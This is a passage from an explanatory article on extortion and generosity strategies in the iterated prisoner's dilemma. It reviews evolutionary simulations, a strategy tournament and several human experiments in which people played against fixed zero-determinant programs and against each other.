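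| Extortioner | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |

A few Pavlov players among defectors do badly, because the defectors exploit their repeated attempts to cooperate. They do better than the defectors only once they make up more than half of the population, which may take very long to happen by chance. Extortioners and defectors get 0 against each other and against their own kind, so while Pavlov is rare, the number of extortioners can drift upwards by chance. Once most players are extortioners, a Pavlov player earns 0.42 from each of them, while they earn nothing from each other. Pavlov then takes over, and Pavlov players get 2 from each other, which is enough to keep defectors out.

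In the simulations, tit for tat was slightly better than extortion at helping populations move out of defection, because selection favors it over defectors and it does not have to rely on drift. The last step also requires payoffs that protect Pavlov from defectors, which in the donation game means a benefit more than twice the cost. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a constant defector averages 3 against Pavlov, the same as another Pavlov player, so a Pavlov population would have no payoff advantage to keep defectors out.

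### Small populations

A player never plays against herself, which matters in a small population. Suppose that all but one of N players are extortioners, and that the other, a newcomer, cooperates enough to gain g points above P in every match. Each extortioner gains χg in her match with the newcomer and nothing in her other matches, so her average gain over N − 1 matches is χg/(N − 1). The newcomer does better on average only if N − 1 is greater than χ. With χ = 3 the population must have more than four members, and with χ = 10 more than eleven.

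Hilbe and colleagues give the same threshold for Pavlov against extortioners and illustrate it with χ = 100. In their donation game, Pavlov gets 2 from Pavlov and 0.01 from an extortioner, while an extortioner gets 1.13 from Pavlov and 0 from another extortioner. In an infinite population with 40% Pavlov players, Pavlov averages 0.81 and extortion 0.45. In a population of five with the same proportions and payoffs, each of the two Pavlov players meets one other Pavlov player and three extortioners, and averages 0.51. Each extortioner meets two Pavlov players and two other extortioners, and averages more than Pavlov, at 0.57.

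In a population of two, the extortioner meets only her victim, which is the case Press and Dyson analyzed. Dyson's reading of the tournament is correct in this setting, because the player with more wins also has the higher average score.

Hilbe and colleagues tested how large a population has to be before extortion fails by letting players adopt any memory-one strategy. They drew ten million mutants at random for populations of 2 to 100 players and measured how often the population was close to extortion, to score-setting or to zero-determinant strategies in general. All three groups appeared more often than chance would predict only in small populations, up to about ten players with the chosen payoffs. In populations of more than 20, over 98% of residents played strategies resembling Pavlov. When players could also meet themselves, extortion became negligible above a population size of five,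 which confirms that most of extortion's success in small populations comes from players not having to play against themselves.

### Two separate populations

Extortion can also last in a large population if its victims belong to a different one. Hosts and their microbes are an example, and Hilbe and colleagues also mention buyers and sellers. Hosts that extort microbes never play against other hosts, so they don't meet each other even when they become common.

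Separating the two populations is not enough to sustain extortion, because an extortioner can still score more by always defecting against the cooperators she has produced. Extortion lasts only if the extortioners, here the hosts, evolve too slowly to switch to constant defection.

Hilbe and colleagues simulated 40 hosts, each with its own 20 microbes, in the same donation game. All players began as unconditional cooperators. When hosts and microbes evolved at the same rate, both ended up defecting. In another run, the microbes evolved 200 times as fast as the hosts. They gained at first by adapting to their hosts and exploiting them. Over 2,000 host generations, however, the hosts evolved to extort and the microbes evolved to cooperate. The hosts' average surplus was eventually more than ten times that of the microbes, and the hosts scored more than the 2 points that mutual cooperation would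 have given them.

Biologists call an advantage for the slower-evolving side the Red King effect, in contrast to the better-known Red Queen effect, which favors the faster side. The hosts are much like player X in Press and Dyson's original contest, who keeps her strategy fixed, and the microbes are like player Y, who changes his step by step to improve his score. Slow evolution keeps the hosts committed to their strategy, whereas a human extortioner would have to stubbornly refuse to change.

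### Why selection favors generosity

In the Edge discussion, Sigmund and Nowak predicted that extortion would fail. If two players each guarantee themselves twice the other's gain, they wrote, both get nothing. They concluded that only a rule that guarantees others as much as oneself does not defeat itself in a population, which leads back to tit for tat.

Generous zero-determinant strategies do best against copies of themselves, whereas extortionate ones do worst. A generous strategy guarantees the other player at least as much as its user gets. It enforces the relation R − s_X = χ(R − s_Y), under which the two scores are equal at R instead of P. When two generous players meet, both relations hold only if each player gets R.

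Suppose that generous players with χ = 2 share a population with extortioners whose χ is 3. In a match between them, the extortioner gets 2.2 and the generous player gets 1.4. But generous players get 3 from each other, while extortioners get only 1, so generous players have the higher average whatever the mixture. Against a constant defector, a generous player gets 0.78 and the defector gets 1.89. Generous players do better than defectors on average only when they make up more than a sixth of the population.

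Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out how generous a strategy can afford to be. They call a strategy robust if no newcomer has more than a 1/N chance of taking over a population of N players who use it. That is the chance a newcomer would have if strategies made no difference to survival. They assumed weak selection, meaning that scores affect the odds of being copied only slightly. A generous zero-determinant strategy is then robust against every other strategy, including those with longer memories, if and only if

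χ ≤ (2N − 1)/(N + 1).

They define χ as the reciprocal of the χ used here, so their formula is the inverse. The limit on χ is 1.25 for three players, 1.73 for ten and 1.97 for a hundred, and it approaches 2 as the population grows. The tournament's ZDGTFT-2, which has χ = 2, lies just outside this limit.

The number 2 follows from a known rule about large populations. Under weak selection, a newcomer's strategy is favored to take over if it would outscore the residents when a third of the population used it. Suppose that newcomers get the full 3 from each other, but that in matches between newcomers and generous players, the newcomers fall short of 3 by d points and the generous players by χd. When newcomers are a third of the population, they meet generous players in two thirds of their matches and fall short by 2d/3 on average. Generous players meet newcomers in a third of theirs and fall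 short by χd/3 on average, so they outscore the newcomers as long as χ is below 2.

Too much generosity fails for the same reason. As χ grows without bound, a generous strategy turns into the score-setting strategy that gives every opponent 3, and a defector can exploit it without loss. Tit for tat, at the other end of the range, treats both players' losses equally. Stewart and Plotkin don't count it as robust, and a single mistaken defection is enough to end steady cooperation between two tit-for-tat players.

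They also proved that in any population of more than two players, selection favors replacing every zero-determinant strategy whose line crosses the diagonal below R, which includes all extortioners. They simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players that started with extortion and could mutate only to other zero-determinant strategies. On average, the crossing point moved up from P to R.

Strategies outside the zero-determinant class can also be generous. Akin calls a strategy "good" if two players who use such strategies get R each, neither can gain by switching, and a player who pushes the other below R by switching also falls below R. Stewart and Plotkin showed that the generous zero-determinant strategies are exactly the good ones. In their donation game, Pavlov is also good but isn't generous, and they found a strategy that selection favors to replace it.

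When they allowed all memory-one strategies, populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous zero-determinant strategies as expected by chance. Zero-determinant strategies as a whole still did worse than chance, as Hilbe and colleagues had found. The two results are consistent because the generous strategies are a small part of the family, which also means that populations were not necessarily near them most of the time. Strategies close to Pavlov also did very well in these simulations, and defectors tended to win in the smallest populations.

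Nowak's 2026 simulations suggest that the tendency is more general. Large populations learned to take turns when doing so gave higher payoffs. The pattern that spread was the one that earned players the most from one another, and extortioners earn only P from one another.

### Detecting extortion from play

Real players, and most computer programs, do not follow four fixed probabilities. Knight and colleagues wanted to know whether successful strategies nevertheless behave like extortioners towards some opponents. They recorded how often a player cooperated after each of the four outcomes and measured how far these rates lay from the nearest point on the plane that contains the extortionate strategies. With the usual payoffs the squared distance works out as

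p₄² + (1 − 3p₁ + 2p₂ + 2p₃)²/17.

It is zero for an exact extortioner, 0.06 for a constant defector and 1.24 for both Pavlov and a constant cooperator. The nearest point also gives an estimate of χ, and play counts as extortion only if χ is above 1. The estimate for the constant defector is negative, so its play does not count as extortion.

This method tolerates noise that makes an exact test fail. In the 20-round match described earlier, EXTORT-2's observed rates failed the exact test, but their squared distance is only 0.04 and the estimated factor is 1.94, close to the true value of 2. Knight and colleagues found, though, that some players' behavior takes many more rounds to identify.

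They applied the method to a tournament of 204 strategies from the Axelrod library.

| Rank by score | Strategy | Score per round | Matches won | Rounds of mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | 2.94 | 23% | 9% |
| 4 | PSO Gambler Mem1 | 2.91 | 21% | 13% |
| 31 | ZDGTFT-2 | 2.72 | 0% | 8% |
| 69 | Tit for tat | 2.64 | 0% | 16% |
| 88 | Pavlov | 2.62 | 10% | 12% |
| 168 | ZD-SET-2 | 1.98 | 45% | 42% |
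| 200 | EXTORT-2 | 1.82 | 85% | 65% |
| 203 | Always defect | 1.81 | 93% | 80% |
| 204 | Handshake | 1.81 | 87% | 74% |

The gap between wins and points is even wider than in 2012. Extortioners with χ = 3 and χ = 4 finished right beside EXTORT-2, so the size of χ hardly mattered against these opponents. Handshake, which finished last, opens with a fixed signal, cooperates with any player that returns it and defects against everyone else. Few of the other 203 entrants return the signal, so using it to recognize partners helped Handshake little.

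The highest scorers cooperated with each other and came close to extortion only against many of the weaker entrants. Knight and colleagues see this as the selective behavior that Adami and Hintze had imagined. It arose without anyone designing it, because Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) had produced these strategies with learning algorithms set to maximize the score against more than 170 opponents. That training also gave the strategies an advantage in a tournament against similar opponents.

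The measurements do not prove that a strategy recognizes its opponent. When an outcome never occurs in a match, the method substitutes the player's overall cooperation rate. Tit for tat against a constant cooperator therefore looks like a constant cooperator, with a squared distance of 1.24 from the plane, although its true distance is zero. Its squared distance averaged 0.77 across the whole tournament, although its rule never changed. PSO Gambler Mem1, which finished fourth, remembers only one round. The winner is a better candidate for recognition, because its reply depends partly on the opponent's first two moves.

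Knight and colleagues then let the tournament's strategies compete as a population, starting from equal shares and leaving out those that used the length of the match. Only 39 kept a share above 1%, all of them high scorers in the tournament. The largest shares went to EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 and Evolved HMM 5, which had finished first and second. Survivors tended to be far from extortion in most matches and close to it in a few. The average, median and spread of a strategy's distances from extortion accounted for about 65% of the variation in final shares. A similar analysis accounted for only about 32% of the variation in how often a single newcomer takes over a small population.

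## Experiments with human players

Extortion earns more than fair play only if the opponent responds by cooperating. Since 2013, researchers have tested whether people do, first with computer programs in the role of X and then in games where people could extort each other.

### Extortion and generosity over 60 rounds

In the first of these experiments, Hilbe and colleagues had 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg play 60 rounds each against a program. The payoffs were the usual ones at 10 cents a point, so mutual cooperation paid €0.30 and mutual defection €0.10. The researchers told the students the game would last many rounds, but didn't say how many, or who or what the opponent was. Six students took part in each session, seated behind partitions, so they could easily have assumed they were playing each other.

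Each student played against one of four zero-determinant programs, with χ = 3 in the strong versions and χ = 1.5 in the mild ones. The table gives average points per round. The students' scores against the mild programs are estimates based on the linear relation that each program enforces between the two players' scores.

| Program | Strategy | Students | Program's score | Students' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
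| Strong extortion | (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0) | 16 | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| Mild extortion | (6/7, 0, 11/14, 0) | 14 | 2.08 | about 1.7 |
| Mild generosity | (1, 1/13, 1, 2/13) | 14 | 2.35 | about 2.6 |
| Strong generosity | (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11) | 16 | 2.37 | 2.80 |

The extortionate programs outscored their human partners and the generous ones scored less than theirs, as the theory predicts. But the generous programs earned 18% more than the extortionate ones, because students cooperated with them in 68% of rounds and with the extortionate ones in only 34%. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. With the extortionate ones it rose from 30% to 40%, which could be due to chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program refused to cooperate, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous one.

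Refusing to cooperate reduced both sides' earnings. A student who always cooperated with the strong extortioner would have earned about 1.91 points a round and given the program 3.73. The average student earned about €3.80 less over the match than full cooperation would have brought, and the program earned about €10.80 less. Hilbe and colleagues estimated that when a student cooperated 10% less, the student lost 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9. The program's loss was 2.6 times the student's, which is close to the ratios in experiments where people can pay to have someone else fined.

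### Why the students held back

The financial incentive to cooperate does not explain the difference between the two kinds of program, because it was slightly larger with the strong extortioner. By always cooperating instead of always defecting, a student could gain 0.91 points a round against the strong extortioner and 0.77 against the strongly generous program.

Hilbe and colleagues considered whether 60 rounds were too few for students to learn that cooperating earned them more. They thought this could not explain the gap, because the generous programs were just as complex. However, the generous programs were easier to learn from because they always cooperated in the round after a student cooperated, whereas the strong extortioner did so with a probability of 54% or 69%.

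The researchers preferred to explain the results by reciprocity and a wish for fair outcomes. Students cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected, and more than half said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. Reciprocity alone could account for most of the difference in how often students cooperated with the extortionate and generous programs. In the long run, a player who followed only those two percentages would cooperate in about 37% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 63% against the generous ones, compared with actual figures of 34% and 68%. Extortioners defect more, and a reciprocator defects more in return, so students could resist extortion without recognizing it.

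Fixed percentages cannot explain why cooperation with the generous programs rose during the match. McAvoy and colleagues reanalyzed the data for the two strong programs and found that cooperation started at about 31%. By the last three rounds, it had reached 85% with the generous program but only 33% with the extortioner. In their simulations, selfish learners came to cooperate fully with both programs, so the students behaved more like the learners that also tried to narrow the gap between the scores. This supports the fairness explanation, although the generous program's more reliable responses may also have encouraged cooperation.

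### The opposite result in 2016

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), Wang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with 256 students at Zhejiang University. They used the usual payoffs and paid the students according to their scores. The two programs played the same strong strategies as in the earlier experiment, so the choice of strategies cannot explain the different results.

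Matches lasted at least 60 rounds in some groups and at least 500 in others, after which each round had a 10% chance of being the last. The researchers told half of the students that they would play a fixed computer program, and the other half only that they would play a fixed opponent. Combining these conditions with two different programs gave eight groups of 32 students.

| Rounds | What students knew | Program with the higher score | Students' cooperation with the extortioner |
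|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A fixed opponent | Generous | No clear trend |
| 500 | A fixed opponent | Generous | Fell |
| 60 | A computer program | No significant difference | No clear trend |
| 500 | A computer program | Extortionate | Rose |

In the long matches against a known program, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous program 2.26. From the linear relation each program enforces between the two players' scores, the students averaged about 1.65 against the extortioner and 2.75 against the generous program. Their cooperation rate with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Over the whole match, they cooperated with it about as often as with the generous program.

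This is the best result for extortion in any of the experiments with programs, but the comparison favors it. The generous program was so forgiving that a constant defector would have limited it to 0.69 points a round, and its χ of 3 is well outside the range that Stewart and Plotkin found robust in populations. Neither experiment included tit for tat, which gives up much less to defectors. Half of the extortionate programs earned more than the 3 points a round that mutual cooperation yields, but the average for all of them over the whole match was slightly below 3. It rose above 3 only late in the match, reaching 3.13 in the last 60 rounds, still 0.6 below what they would have earned if their human opponents had always cooperated.

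### Knowing that the partner is a machine

The extortionate program outscored the generous one only when students had been told about the program they were playing and had 500 rounds to learn. When students had not been told, their cooperation with the extortionate program fell over 500 rounds, and the generous program's lead was clearer than in the short matches. In 60-round matches, telling students about the program removed the generous program's lead but did not put the extortionate program ahead.

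Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from another person. Students who knew about the program were more willing to cooperate after it had defected. But students who knew they faced "a fixed computer program" could also infer that it would never change its terms. They may have cared about fairness as much as ever and cooperated because refusing could not get them a better offer. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. Pairing students with a person who is visibly bound to a fixed strategy would be one way to do so, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would treat such an opponent like a computer. They compare the known program to a state institution or a leading firm with a rigid policy.

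Milinski's review says that the 2016 study found "similar results" to the 2014 one. The extortioner outscored its partners in both studies, but the studies differed on how extortion compared with generosity. The review also says that people gave in to the extortioner for the first half of the 60 rounds and then punished it. In the 2014 figures, however, cooperation with the extortioners was low at the start and slightly higher at the end.

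### Whether a friendly face helps

In an online experiment with 321 people, de Melo and Terada (2020), in *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, tested whether an extortioner could win people over by appearing friendly. The experiment again used the two strong strategies. The game lasted 20 rounds, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2 (the usual ones plus two), and each point earned a ticket in a $30 lottery. Participants believed they were playing another person, whose feelings they could see on an animated face.

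Participants cooperated about 31 percentage points less with the extortioner than with the generous program, and their cooperation with the extortioner also fell faster. For some participants, the program's face showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting them, while for others the two emotions were reversed. The first, friendlier pattern raised cooperation with the generous program but had no effect with the extortioner, and participants found it less genuine when it came from an extortioner.

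Angelika-Nikita, de Melo and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotion*, looked at how the same participants felt after each round. People took more pleasure in cooperating when their partner's expressions were friendly, even if the partner was exploiting them, but their decisions depended more on what the partner did. An extortioner with friendly expressions may therefore make people feel better about the game without getting more cooperation from them.

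Pulcu (2024), in *Individualistic attitudes in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma undermine evolutionary fitness*, concludes that people fail to escape extortion by selfish opponents, but the evidence is less direct. Pulcu took data from 50 people who had made offers to computerized responders in an ultimatum game and reclassified the offers and replies as cooperation or defection. The selfish responder earned more than the people making the offers. However, it accepted or rejected each offer according to how the money was split, not by a zero-determinant strategy, so the study does not test extortion in Press and Dyson's sense.

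### What a programmed partner cannot show

When people play against a program, researchers know exactly what strategy each person is facing and can work out how many points that person loses by refusing to cooperate. Hilbe and colleagues point out that this is almost impossible when two people play each other. Someone who defects against an opponent whose strategy is unknown may be giving up points to punish the opponent, or may be making the best reply.

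But the programs' strategies were fixed, so a student who defected for 60 rounds in the hope of better terms had no chance of getting them. A human extortioner, earning 1.92 points a round when mutual cooperation would yield 3, might well offer them, as Chen and Fu predict when the partner is unbending. These experiments therefore cannot show whether refusal works against people, whether people would think of extortion at all, or whether they could resist defecting outright once a partner had started to cooperate.

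### People who can replace their partners

Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, gave some players more power than others and let them choose their own moves. In Kiel and Hamburg, 167 biology students played 60 rounds for the same payoffs as in 2014, without knowing how long the game would last. In each group, one "double player" played separate prisoner's dilemmas against two "single players". In 29 of the 46 groups, a third single player sat out and earned nothing, and after every ten rounds the double player could replace one of the active partners with the idle one.

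The researchers classed a double player as an extortioner if she cooperated at least 10% less than her partners and her most cooperative partner earned more than her least cooperative one. One of the 17 double players who could not replace partners met this definition, compared with 13 of the 29 who could. The table compares those 13 with the other 16, in points per interaction.

| Double players who could replace partners | Their cooperation | Partners' cooperation | Their score | Partners' score |
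|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 extortioners | 37% | 59% | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| 16 others | 52% | 52% | 2.21 | 2.21 |

The threat of replacement made refusing to cooperate much riskier. In the ordinary game, a player who refuses can still guarantee himself 1 point a round, but an idle player gets nothing. Single players who cooperated in half their rounds or fewer had a 51% chance of losing their place, compared with 17% for the rest. The few who tried to resist an extortioner usually soon lost their places.

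Hilbe and colleagues treat the difference between 2.71 and 2.21 as the net benefit of extortion. This probably overstates the benefit, because whether a player counts as an extortioner depends partly on whether she succeeded. A double player who tried to extort her partners but was refused would have cooperated about as little as they did, and so would count among the 16 others. The successful extortioners also averaged less than the 3 points a player gets from mutual cooperation, although some players with the power of replacement earned more, up to 3.43.

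### A bonus for outscoring the partner

Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, kept the two players' power equal but, in some pairs, gave a €10 bonus to a player who finished at least 10% ahead. They analyzed 49 rounds from each of 51 pairs of students in Kiel, again with the 2014 payoffs and without announcing the length of the game. The table gives averages per player, excluding the bonus.

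| Who could win the bonus | Pairs | Cooperation | Points per round | Rounds of mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15 | 55% | 2.31 | 24% |
| One player, chosen at random | 18 | 35% | 1.89 | 46% |
| Either player | 18 | 35% | 1.90 | 45% |

When only one player in each pair could win the €10 bonus, both players knew which one, and 10 of the 18 eligible players won it. Becks and Milinski identified extortion-like players in both bonus treatments. These players beat their partners but earned less from the game itself than players in the more generous pairs without a bonus, so extortion was profitable only because of the bonus.

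Becks and Milinski had expected the partners' defections to discipline the extortioners, and were surprised that they did not. When only one player in a pair could win the bonus, that player even became less willing to return cooperation as the game went on. But the €10 bonus was more than the roughly €9.30 that the average player in those pairs earned from all 49 rounds, and an extortioner who gave in would probably have lost it. The experiment therefore shows that people hold out when they are well paid to do so, but not how they would respond if holding out cost them money and there was no prize for staying ahead. When there was no bonus, Becks and Milinski found nine players who behaved generously and no clear extortioners.

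They also caution that the behavior was not strict extortion. One of their criteria for identifying extortioners was a lead of at least 10%, so the selection itself partly explains those players' advantage over their partners. The partners noticed how they had been treated. Asked whether they would play with the same person again, on a scale from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all), they gave an average of 5.1 to extortioners who were the only player in their pair able to win the bonus, while generous players in pairs without a bonus received an average of 2.0.

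High stakes outside the pairwise game can have a similar effect. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) studied groups that had to raise a fixed sum together or risk losing their money. Because everyone stood to lose if the group fell short, elected representatives could contribute less than their share and rely on the others to make up the difference.

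### Terms that the other player can see

*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* suggests another reason why extortion between people often fails: victims cannot see what they are being offered. In that experiment, 112 students in Trento played an unequal game in which only the second player was tempted to defect on a cooperator. The first player's best choice was to cooperate if the second was likely to cooperate at least a quarter of the time. Mutual cooperation paid each player 4 points, and everyone played at least 20 rounds, each with a new partner.

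When first players could see how often their current partner had cooperated in all earlier rounds, 10 of the 29 second players averaged more than 4 points. When first players could see only the partner's last move, none of the 27 second players did. The result was clearer when players instead submitted a strategy for a computer to carry out. Of the 29 second players whose strategies were visible, 17 got more than 4 points, and none of the others did.

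A player who sees only the last move cannot tell someone who cooperates three quarters of the time from someone who has just stopped cooperating, and most first players in that position responded much like tit for tat. First players who could see the second player's record tolerated some exploitation. Even so, extortion did not reliably benefit the second player. In the round-by-round version, the median second player with a visible record scored 3.84 points, less than they would have scored through mutual cooperation.

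### How many people extort

Milinski's review uses the experiments with representatives, replaceable partners and bonuses to estimate that about 40% of people may be "potential extortioners disguised as nice folks". This figure comes mainly from people whom the researchers had given some advantage. In the replacement experiment, 45% of the double players who could replace partners qualified as extortioners, compared with only 6% of those who could not.

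Milinski also suggests that extortioners would meet each other too often to prosper if they made up more than 40% of a population, but in the evolutionary models that limit varies widely with χ. The students did not compete in an evolving population or copy whoever scored best, so nothing in the experiments would have pushed the share of extortioners towards the limit.
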